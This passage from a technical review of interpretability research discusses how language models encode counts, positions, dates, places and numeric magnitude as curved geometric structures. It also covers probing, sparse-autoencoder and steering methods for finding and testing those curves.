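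Unlike Sinii and Balagansky, Todd and colleagues intervened on the models. They also found the best probe in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an R² of 0.86. When they removed the three main directions of the centroid curve from that layer, the model's average line-breaking error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

They also removed the three directions their probes had found, one for the count itself and two for its cosine and sine. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, although the error grew on longer ones. The model could therefore break lines without the directions from which the probes read the count. One likely reason is that a fitted probe favours directions with little unrelated variation, which need not be the ones in which the curve varies most, so removing them can leave most of the curve in place.

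The clearest sign of the original mechanism in an open model comes from a different task, in which Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". They found three attention heads in layer 18 that respond to the distance from the target length. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one becomes active around the middle, and one peaks just before the end. Haiku's boundary heads divide the work similarly.

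The same heads work when the prompt does not state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The model stores the length of the earlier strings at the delimiters that close them. When the researchers replaced the activations at these delimiters with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

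The heads' keys for different target lengths lie on a curve, and so do their queries for different positions in the string. For two of the three heads, a query matches a key best when the position equals the target length. The similarities also show the ringing seen in Haiku. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication, but it uses a different model and task.

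Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled its pattern near the end of a sentence. They found these near the ends of embedded tweets, DNA sequences, SHA-256 hashes and the padded cells of text tables. They chose the examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples show where the heads respond but do not show that the model depends on the heads there.

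### Brackets, indentation and tables

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves representing five other quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the best test score for each probe, followed by the number of principal components needed to capture 90 percent of the variance among the centroids. The scores are accuracies, except for numeric magnitude, where they are R².

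| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column, 0–8 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1 |
| Indentation level, 0–5 | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 2–3 (1 in Qwen3's middle layers) |
| Table row, 0–14 | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% | 3–4 (1 in Qwen3's middle layers) |
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% | 1 |
| Numeric magnitude, 0–8 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 4–5 |

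A high probe score and a simple shape do not always occur together. The probes read table columns almost perfectly, and the column centroids lie nearly on a line. The probes read indentation almost as well, but it takes more dimensions in the Gemma models. Bracket depth has a one-dimensional arrangement, but the probes got little more than half of the test examples right, compared with at least 99 percent of the training examples.

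The bracket result is also weaker than "one-dimensional" implies. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One component can therefore capture most of the variance by separating "outside any bracket" from "inside one", without encoding a count of open brackets.

An outlier might also explain why Qwen3-4B seems to put indentation and table rows on a single line. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first token's activation in Llama and Mistral models is about 14 times as long as a typical one. Gemma's tokenizer puts a special start token first, but Qwen's does not, so in Qwen the first token of the text itself may have the oversized activation. That token belongs to row 0 and usually to indentation level 0, so it could pull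 the centroid for 0 far from the rest. Bassi and Tomar do not report a check that rules this out.

Centroids can also mislead because they are averages, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge. They can form an orderly row even when the activations for single tokens do not lie near it.

Their test of attention heads does not measure the mechanism found in Haiku either. For each head, they measured the distances between centroids before and after applying the head's query map, and defined a twist score as 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. Qwen3-4B had the highest scores, 0.80 for indentation and 0.72 for numeric magnitude, while no Gemma head exceeded 0.33 on either. But a head that only rotates a curve leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so it scores 0. The twist score therefore cannot show whether a head performs the rotation that Haiku's boundary heads do.

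Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced each activation's component in the three main centroid directions with that of a token with a different label. The probes' accuracy on table columns fell by 65 to 83 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random directions. This shows that the probes depend on those directions, but not whether the models do, because the models' predictions weren't measured.

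### Why numeric magnitude looks disorderly

Numeric magnitude has the least orderly geometry in the study, although other work has found a clean periodic code for number tokens. In the Gemma models, the dictionary features for magnitude have erratic activation patterns. Bassi and Tomar emphasise that none of the top 20 features rises or falls steadily with magnitude, but the same would be true if each feature covered one stretch of a curve. Several differences in method between this study and the other work could explain the disorder.

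The label is the base-10 logarithm of the number, rounded down, so every number from 10 to 99 is labeled 1 and every number from 100 to 999 is labeled 2. If all the numbers in each range are equally common, waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 average to exactly zero over that range. The centroids would then contain no trace of the periodic code, however clean it was.

Bassi and Tomar's label does not explain why the centroids fail to line up by size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five fixed sentences and measured the distances between their activations. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in their logarithms explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in these distances, while differences in the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32 percent. A number's logarithm also explained far more than its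 digit count, which is all that the label keeps for a whole number. Reducing numbers to digit counts therefore discards much of the relevant structure, but averages over tens, hundreds and thousands should still be in order of size.

Splitting numbers into several tokens is not enough to cause the disorder. Mistral's tokenizer splits all 26 of Cacioli's numbers, and their geometry is logarithmic there too. In the addition experiments of *Convergent Evolution*, splitting even encouraged a periodic code. But the result may depend on which token the researcher reads. Gemma-2 and Qwen3 split numbers into single digits, so the activation at the first digit of 4200 cannot yet encode how long the number is. Bassi and Tomar do not specify which digit they used. Even the last digit may be a poor choice for long numbers, since Štefánik and colleagues found that its activation loses information about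 tokens further back.

The surrounding text is the best-supported explanation. Bassi and Tomar took their numbers from ordinary web pages, where a number's size is related to its role. Four-digit numbers, for example, are often years, so their centroid will partly represent dates. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probes for the logarithm were nearly perfect on a fixed template but reached an R² of only 0.51 on scientific papers, close to Bassi and Tomar's 0.54 to 0.69. Probes fitted to one notation, decimal or scientific, also did much worse on the other, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.34. The paper suggests that numbers with different roles may occupy different subspaces.

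Štefánik and colleagues' probes did well on ordinary text, but the numbers in that text were randomly substituted, and the probes had far more data than Bassi and Tomar's. Bassi and Tomar fitted their probes to 4,000 activations, and the training R² was above 0.93 in every model, so overfitting also lowers their test scores. Running Bassi and Tomar's analysis on Cacioli's fixed sentences would separate the effect of context from that of the label.

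Even an orderly geometry would not show that the model uses it. Cacioli moved activations along the direction for magnitude while the model compared two quantities. In an early layer, this affected the comparison 4.1 times as much as moving them along random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

### Token position

A token's position in the whole text was one of the first quantities researchers found on a curve. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and these vectors form a helix when plotted along their main components. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) reports a similar shape inside another transformer. Averaging the activations at each position over 1,000 sentences cancelled most of the content and left a helix in three dimensions, although the position code at the input used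 all 128 dimensions.

Despite its helix, GPT-2 has the worst character-count probes and the least orderly centroids in the T-Tech comparison. You can't tell how many characters have passed since the last newline just from knowing that a token is the 300th in the text.

Most newer models use rotary position encoding instead of position vectors. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that this method rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on where they are in the text.

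Absolute position still has some effect on attention scores. Ruscio and colleagues fitted the scores of three such models with a separate value for every distance between tokens, then measured how much more variance the absolute positions explained. The average was between 1 and 2 percent, and the maximum was 24 percent, for one head in Mistral-7B. Most of the effect came from the first 25 tokens.

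Ruscio and colleagues trace it to two sources. The first is that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so attention is divided among more tokens later in the text. The second is position information in the residual stream, some of which comes from the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its activation is identical in every text that begins with the same start token. They separated the two sources by letting tokens attend in both directions, but this also changes the activations, so the split is approximate.

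This position information doesn't lie mainly along one direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the effect by only 3 percent. The rest could lie on a curve or have no simple shape. Ruscio and colleagues did not average activations by position, so their results don't show which.

### Order learned from comparisons

A straight line may be enough to represent some ordered quantities. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers to compare only neighbouring items in a hidden ranking of 10 to 20 items, then tested them on items further apart. When the models succeeded on the test, their embeddings lay along one main axis. For 15 items, position on this axis correlated with rank at 0.96. The models were also more confident when comparing items further apart.

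Singh offers a proof that a line is the cheapest solution. Suppose the model compares items by their scores along one fixed direction, and neighbouring scores must differ by at least a margin γ. Anything in an embedding outside that direction makes the vector longer without helping the comparison, so a penalty on length removes it. For N items ranked from 0 to N − 1, the shortest vectors that satisfy the margin have the scores

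sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

which are evenly spaced along a line. The result depends on the assumption that the model reads a single direction. It does not show that training leads a model to read order that way.

The items at the ends of the trained models' rankings were further apart than those in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each. The proof includes that fact and still gives even spacing, so the stretching needs another explanation. The ordered arrangement also weakened as training continued, and Singh analysed each model at the point where it did best on the test.

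There is less evidence from a language model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the leading components correlated with the value of the digits 0 to 9 at about 0.81, but the token "0" lay far from the others. For the months the correlation was 0.41, as one would expect if they form a loop. The probe directions for digits, months and size adjectives were nearly perpendicular to each other, so the model does not seem to have one general direction for order. Singh did not intervene on any of these directions.

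### When a quantity gets a clean curve

Bassi and Tomar propose that a quantity gets a clean one-dimensional code when the model can compute it from the token alone, and they give bracket depth and table column as examples. Neither example fits well, because the model has to use earlier tokens to compute both. An opening bracket looks the same at depth 1 and depth 7, and the vertical bar between table cells looks the same in every column. The character count is a stronger counterexample, since it depends on every token in the line and has the best-documented curve.

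The results fit better with an explanation based on how the model has to use the quantity. In line-breaking and the countdown tasks, it has to distinguish many closely spaced values and detect when one number approaches another. Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the only two models in which researchers have examined the relevant attention heads, both do this with a pair of matching curves. Singh's task only requires deciding which item ranks higher, and the models learned something close to a line. For brackets, much of what Gemma-2-2B represents is whether the text is inside one at all.

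This explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and Pythia-160m does not fit it well. Its centroids are about as compact as those of the stronger models and its probe scores are similar, but it misses almost two-thirds of the line ends. A model can evidently have an orderly code for the count before it can use the code well. A direct test would be to train the same small model on wrapped text with different demands, such as exact line limits in one version and loose limits in another, and compare the curves.

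## Methods that search for the curve: years, places and sparse dictionaries

Researchers who study character counts can wrap text at any width and average thousands of activations for each count. This isn't possible with facts about the world. Only a limited number of well-known films came out in 1953, and the activation for each title also reflects the film's genre, language and fame, so the centroid for 1953 is noisy. Release dates and map coordinates, which were first studied with plain linear probes, have therefore become test cases for methods that look for a curve by other means.

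### A flat map and a straight timeline

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 places in the United States and 31,321 songs, films and books, among other sets. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and fitted regression probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. They also fitted MLP probes with 256 hidden units to check whether a nonlinear readout would do better. The table gives R² on held-out names.

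| Model and probe | World places | US places | Songs, films and books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.788 |
| Llama 2 7B, MLP | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 70B, linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Llama 2 70B, MLP | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.884 |

The MLP probe scored only slightly higher than the linear probe on places, and no higher on release dates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can decode. Only the weaker claim follows, because even if the years lie along a bent curve, some linear combination of its coordinates can give the year. The scores also don't rule out finer structure, since an R² of 0.788 means a typical error of about nine years for works spread evenly over 70 years.

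Gurnee and Tegmark raised a different worry themselves. A model might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country instead of a map. A probe could then weight each feature by its country's latitude, add them up, and place every town at the centre of its country. To test this, they left whole countries or decades out of the probe's training data. For each name, they measured the share of names whose predictions landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 2 70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in omitted countries, but only from 0.105 to 0.122 for works from omitted decades.

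The probes placed countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction from the rest of the map, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. The same errors could arise if the model represents places on a curved surface, because a probe that matches latitude on one part of the surface can become inaccurate on another.

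### Fitting the function and the readout together

An ordinary probe fixes its target, such as the year, and looks for a direction that predicts it. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in May 2026, leaves the target open as well. It looks for any function f of the year that a linear readout can predict, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

Here zᵢ is the year of work i and xᵢ is its activation. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large weights, and the third penalises functions that bend sharply, which keeps f from fitting noise in individual titles. The function must also have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. Otherwise the best solution would set both f and w to zero, giving zero error but no information about the year.

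The fitting procedure alternates between two ordinary regressions:

1. Hold f fixed and find the weights w that best predict its values from the activations.
2. Hold w fixed and fit a smooth function of the year to the readout's outputs.
3. Rescale this function to variance one, then return to the first step until nothing changes.

Modell proves that this reaches the best solution from almost any starting point. The procedure then repeats to find further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a final regression gives their directions, as in the lemma behind the probe.

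Modell applied the method to Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, filtered to 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. At every layer of Llama 2 7B, the function of time that could be read most accurately was very close to the year itself, and its R² closely tracked that of an ordinary probe for the year. Several other functions of time could also be read, including the five that together separate the decades.

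For places, the probe found a function of location with a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, the ordinary targets. Three functions were much more readable than the rest. To interpret the top 32 functions, Modell applied a Varimax rotation, which recombines functions so that each is close to zero over most of the map. Many of the rotated functions were each concentrated on a single state.

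The original probes therefore correctly showed that the year and the coordinates are linearly readable, but they missed most of the other functions that are too. It is less clear what these extra functions represent. Modell used the same rotation to find the decades, and it can turn almost any handful of slow waves into separate bumps. The bumps show that a linear readout can distinguish dates to within roughly a decade, but not that the model has a feature for each decade.

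The concern about countries also applies to states. Whether a place is in Texas depends on its coordinates, so a yes-or-no feature for Texas would also count as a function of location. If the model had only a list of such features, the Manifold Probe would find them, smooth over the state borders and produce a folded sheet. Leaving whole states out of the training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, would help to show whether the model has a list or a map, but Modell reports no such test.

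The method needs a label for every example and a choice of basic functions from which to build f. For the largest models, it may also need tens of thousands of examples. When fewer are available, Modell suggests first reducing the activations with PCA, though this could discard small components that matter.

### Steering the release date

To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell chose 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and had the model complete a sentence about each work's release date. At the last token of the title, he added 100 times the vector for a target year, taken from a three-dimensional version of the fitted curve. He did this for 70 target years in each of 32 layers and recorded how likely the model was to answer within two years of the target.

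The intervention made the target years more likely. It worked best in layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out, and its success also varied a good deal with the target year. The model remained about as likely to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. This is good evidence that the model uses information in the subspace the probe found.

The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20, although the date remained readable at the same token. Later tokens have probably copied the date by then. Modell plotted the curve at layer 16, where changing it already had much less effect. He also compared the steered model with the unsteered one, but not with a model steered along the straight direction for the year, so the test doesn't show that the bends matter.

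### A probe for every value on a grid

In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) propose linear field probing, which replaces the single probe with a family of probes, one weight vector for each value of the quantity. Together the vectors trace a shape in activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that this shape determines which functions of the quantity are linearly readable, which is the span rule stated in terms of the probes. The 150-way classification probe for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one such family.

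*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies the method to a language model's estimate of the mean of a normal distribution. At every layer, the researchers trained classifiers for nine means from 300 to 700, in steps of 50. They checked that the classifiers separated the nine values, that classifiers for neighbouring values had similar weights, and that the family of classifiers extended to values between the nine. The last check matters most for a claim about a continuous curve, because classifiers for the seven days of the week could pass the first two even though the activations for those days form separate clusters with nothing in between.

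Linear field probing needs labels and a grid of values, but no guess about the curve's shape. However, it finds the shape of the probes' weights, which can differ from the shape of the activations. If the activations scatter in the same way around every centroid, the best weights are the centroids multiplied by the inverse of the scatter. This stretches the curve in directions with little noise and shrinks it in noisy ones, so a slight bend in a low-noise direction can look as important as the main sweep of the curve.

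### Testing one shape against another

Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS) starts from a guess about the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, express each guess as a rule for the distance between two labels. On a circle of calendar dates, for example, 31 December is next to 1 January, while on a line they are as far apart as possible. A standard algorithm turns the distances into ideal positions, and a linear regression maps the activations onto those positions. The score, called stress, compares the distances after mapping with the ideal ones on examples left out of the fit:

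S = Σ (mapped distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

Lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, half circles, circles, separate clusters and logarithmic versions of the open shapes. Their prompts described three people and asked a question such as who was born first. Calendar dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a logarithmic line. But the duration labels were spaced logarithmically, which Tiblias and colleagues say could have produced the result.

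The best shape also depended on the question. The activations at the prompt's last token arranged the dates in a circle when the prompt asked who did something first, but in clusters by season when it asked who did it in spring. A curve found at one token of one kind of prompt may therefore not be the only way the model arranges that quantity.

Different shapes often had nearly the same stress. In repeated cross-validation, the best shape was usually not clearly better than the next one to three. Tiblias and colleagues then drew 500 random resamples of the data and found a single best shape for every task but one. That task had only two labels, warm and cold, which any of the shapes can fit. Because the resamples all come from the same data, drawing more of them makes a small difference more statistically significant without making it larger.

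Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may build several valid representations of the same quantity, but a single curve could also explain the close scores. SMDS tests whether some linear map turns the activations into a given shape, and a curve in several dimensions can pass that test for many shapes. For example, a generalized helix can be projected linearly onto a straight line or a circle. A good fit to a circle therefore shows only that some linear projection of the model's curve is a circle, and the curve itself may have a different shape.

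Maps of the world show this too. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post by jacob_drori, probes trained to predict three-dimensional coordinates recovered a globe, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had recovered a flat map. By the span rule, one curved surface can supply both readouts. Tiblias and colleagues compared shapes for cities directly, and a sphere fitted best in all three models they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 2.29 on the negative logarithm of stress, against 2.12 for the runner-up.

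SMDS can reject a shape that has no basis in the activations. When the labels were shuffled, the score for durations on a line fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5. But a well-defined shape did not reliably indicate that a model could answer the questions, since Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B had such shapes and answered no better than chance.

### Whose shape is it?

A shape found in the activations can also be real but encode a different quantity from the one it was attributed to. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the number helix. At the equals sign of two-digit additions and multiplications, they fitted six named shapes to the activations for each of 108 quantities, such as the last digit of the answer. They accepted a shape only if it had much stronger Bayesian evidence than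 a cubic polynomial, using a measure that penalises unused flexibility. In all 338 of the clearest comparisons, the best-supported shape was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value.

Kumar and colleagues then removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 is 21, so a shape found for the last digit may belong to that partial product instead. They counted a shape as the quantity's own if the evidence for it grew after the removal, and as inherited otherwise. Of 1,330 verdicts, 81 percent were "inherited". Only 46 cases passed all four tests, for readability, shape, ownership and effect on the output.

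Part of the 81 percent follows from arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues point out that the last digit of a product depends entirely on the partial product, so removing the partial product was bound to remove the last digit's shape too. Inherited shapes also affected the models' answers about as often as owned ones did. Finding that a shape is inherited is therefore a reason to doubt the name a researcher gives it, but is little evidence about whether the model uses it. The same check would be useful for release dates, where genre or style could account for some of the curve.

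### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

The methods described so far all start with a quantity the researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders don't, but their basic unit is a single direction, and their training favours using few directions at a time or keeping total activity low.

On a circle of radius 1, the penalty on total activity encourages an SAE to use more directions than it needs. Four directions, one each way along two axes, can rebuild every point exactly. A point at 45 degrees then uses two of them, each with an activity of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If the SAE adds a direction at 45 degrees, it can rebuild the point equally well with a total of 1, which lowers the penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of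 directions divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs.

This could be a serious waste. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as a budget of N directions that training distributes among the features in the data. The i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n directions reduce a feature's loss in proportion to n^−β. If β is greater than α, extra directions mostly go to new features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it pays to keep subdividing the common curves, and the number of features found grows only as

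N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In a simulation with one common curve and otherwise simple yes-or-no features, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the directions in SAEs for Gemma models are active. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their formula, which would favour the harmless case. The geometry may matter more. When the points on a synthetic curve or sphere also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's intensity varied, the SAEs stopped at about two directions per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, but they did not test rippled curves.

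Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded directions in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and found few. In one SAE, every active direction that was nearly identical to a neighbour had a neighbour that was never active. Many of these active directions responded to single digits or single letters. They wonder whether the SAE had started to split a curve among several directions during training, and some of those directions then stopped activating.

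### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured how SAEs divide curves in a language model and distinguished three outcomes. An SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of directions rebuilds every point on it. It shatters the curve if different stretches use almost entirely different directions. Dilution is the intermediate outcome, in which many directions overlap and no small group is enough to rebuild the curve.

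Bhalla and colleagues saw all three outcomes when they trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four directions at a time. The shapes shattered when the SAEs used fewer directions and became diluted when they used more. The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, such as temperature, colour or year, they picked SAE directions one at a time, adding whichever explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after they had picked more directions than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs had diluted these curves.

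Single directions can be easy to interpret without revealing the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the study, describes one direction labelled as cold weather and its effects, and another as extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two directions are ends of one temperature scale.

To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some directions that were active once every ten years and others that covered a particular decade. The first kind responds to the year's last digit, a pattern the Manifold Probe did not find. The difference probably comes from the prompts, because Bhalla and colleagues put years into sentence templates, so the digits were in the text, while a song title rarely includes the song's year. "The curve for years" may therefore refer to different representations in different experiments.

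### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has spread a curve over many directions, a researcher can try to group them again. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping directions that point in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because the directions that span a curve can be perpendicular to each other. They instead group directions by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics. The model gives each pair of directions a coupling that accounts for all the other directions. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two directions belong to the same curve. Negative couplings count because, when an SAE splits a curve into pieces, the directions for different pieces are rarely active together.

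These couplings clearly separated directions for colours, days and temperature, whereas the similarity of the directions did not. The test used only three directions per concept. Without labels, the method then recovered separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with an unexpected group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many directions respond to more than one thing.

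*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which replace each direction in the dictionary with a block of a few directions that switch on together. The coordinates inside an active block can then follow the curve. On artificial data, single blocks recovered the known shapes with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an SAE.

An independent test was less favourable. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) mixed 64 straight and 64 curved features, four at a time, and compared blocks with two ways of grouping an SAE's directions. The table gives the average R² with which each method recovered a feature.

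| Method | Features occur independently | Some features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovers much of what single directions miss, but it does worse when separate features tend to occur together, because it can merge them. For example, temperature and season go together in ordinary text, so an unsupervised grouping method might join them into one surface that the model doesn't have.

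Blocks avoided that problem but sometimes split one curve between two blocks, each holding a different set of its dimensions, which Jerpelea and Ananthram could not fully explain. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. Their blocks had three directions each, too few to represent the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and training failed to sort features properly when they mixed blocks of different sizes. Both teams applied their blocks to image models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on language.

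*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides a language model's activation space into many regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation, so that a chain of flat patches could follow a curve. When Fel and colleagues tried the published version of this method on their artificial mixtures, it broke up or collapsed the shapes. This is probably because the method describes each activation mainly by one region, whereas the mixtures were made by adding several shapes together.

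### The need for a named quantity

The Manifold Probe, linear field probing and SMDS all need a researcher to first choose a quantity and label examples with its values, which is hard for concepts without an obvious scale. The labels also limit what the methods can find. If songs are labelled by year, a probe will describe whatever varies with the year, even if the model organises songs by a mixture of style and fame.

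Unsupervised methods postpone this requirement. Bhalla and colleagues used labelled colours, days and temperatures to choose their grouping method, and someone still had to recognise that the unexpected group concerned scientific uncertainty. A researcher would also need labels to measure how the position along such a curve changes with the text.

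## Changing a quantity by moving along its curve

Intervening on a quantity inside a model can show that the model uses it, which a probe alone cannot do. Experiments that replaced the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and steered release dates in Llama 2 showed such use, but not that the curve's shape mattered. Testing the shape requires comparing movement along the curve with movement along a straight line.

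If the shape matters, the two paths should have different effects. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle. The arc from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday and stays at the same distance from the centre. The midpoint of a straight line between Monday and Thursday is only 22 percent of the radius from the centre. Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days for 67 percent of the arc but for only 29 percent of the line. The output should therefore change steadily along the arc but pass quickly through the middle days along the line. The line may also pass through activations that the model never produces.

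Such unusual activations also make interventions harder to interpret. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in which a model's activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also measured departures from the normal range in real models for three common methods, including DAS and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions.

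Some departures from the model's normal activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. But Grant and colleagues constructed networks in which an unusual activation switches on a pathway that normal inputs don't use, and the output still matches the researcher's prediction. So a successful intervention, though stronger evidence than a successful probe, doesn't prove that the model normally works the same way. Staying on the curve reduces this risk only if the model's own activations occur all along it.

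### Changing a mean without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* compares the two kinds of path for a quantity that can vary continuously. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution.

Lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 produced one curve of activations. Lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 produced another, at right angles to the first. Linear classifiers could read the mean all along its curve at every layer, with an accuracy of 0.87 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 15. But a classifier trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, and no single direction worked over the whole range.

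In the steering test, the researchers moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 along two paths. One was the straight line between the two centroids, and the other was a smooth curve through the centroids for the means in between. Both paths raised the mean of the model's output. On the straight path, the output's standard deviation had risen well above 100 by the time the mean reached 500, while on the curved path it stayed much closer to 100.

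Averaging two activations need not widen the output. Only a normalisation step and a linear map separate the last layer from the model's score for each number. If these scores were exact log-probabilities of normal distributions, then, up to a constant, the average of the scores for means of 300 and 700 would be

½ × [−(x − 300)²/2σ² − (x − 700)²/2σ²] = −(x − 500)²/2σ² + constant

This is the score for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. The extra spread must therefore come from the normalisation or from scores that differ from this ideal. For example, the model might not lower the scores of very unlikely numbers as much as a normal distribution would.

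The model also produces wide outputs without any steering. When the researchers changed the mean of a list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the output's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path may pass through states similar to the model's states just after such a change. These states don't suit a researcher who wants to change only the mean, but the model may still produce them without steering.

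Steering with the probes' own weights worked less well. Adding the difference between the weights for means of 700 and 300 also moved the output's standard deviation far from 100. A path that followed the weights from one mean to the next kept the standard deviation steady only between about 300 and 500. The researchers also tried to predict the centroids for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding movements along the two curves. The predictions did not match the true centroids, so the curves are not independent controls even though they are at right angles.

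### Matching activations with outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

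They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to every possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

This is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table's two correlation columns compare distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve. The two deviation columns show how far the model's outputs were from the output curve during steering, summed over the whole path.

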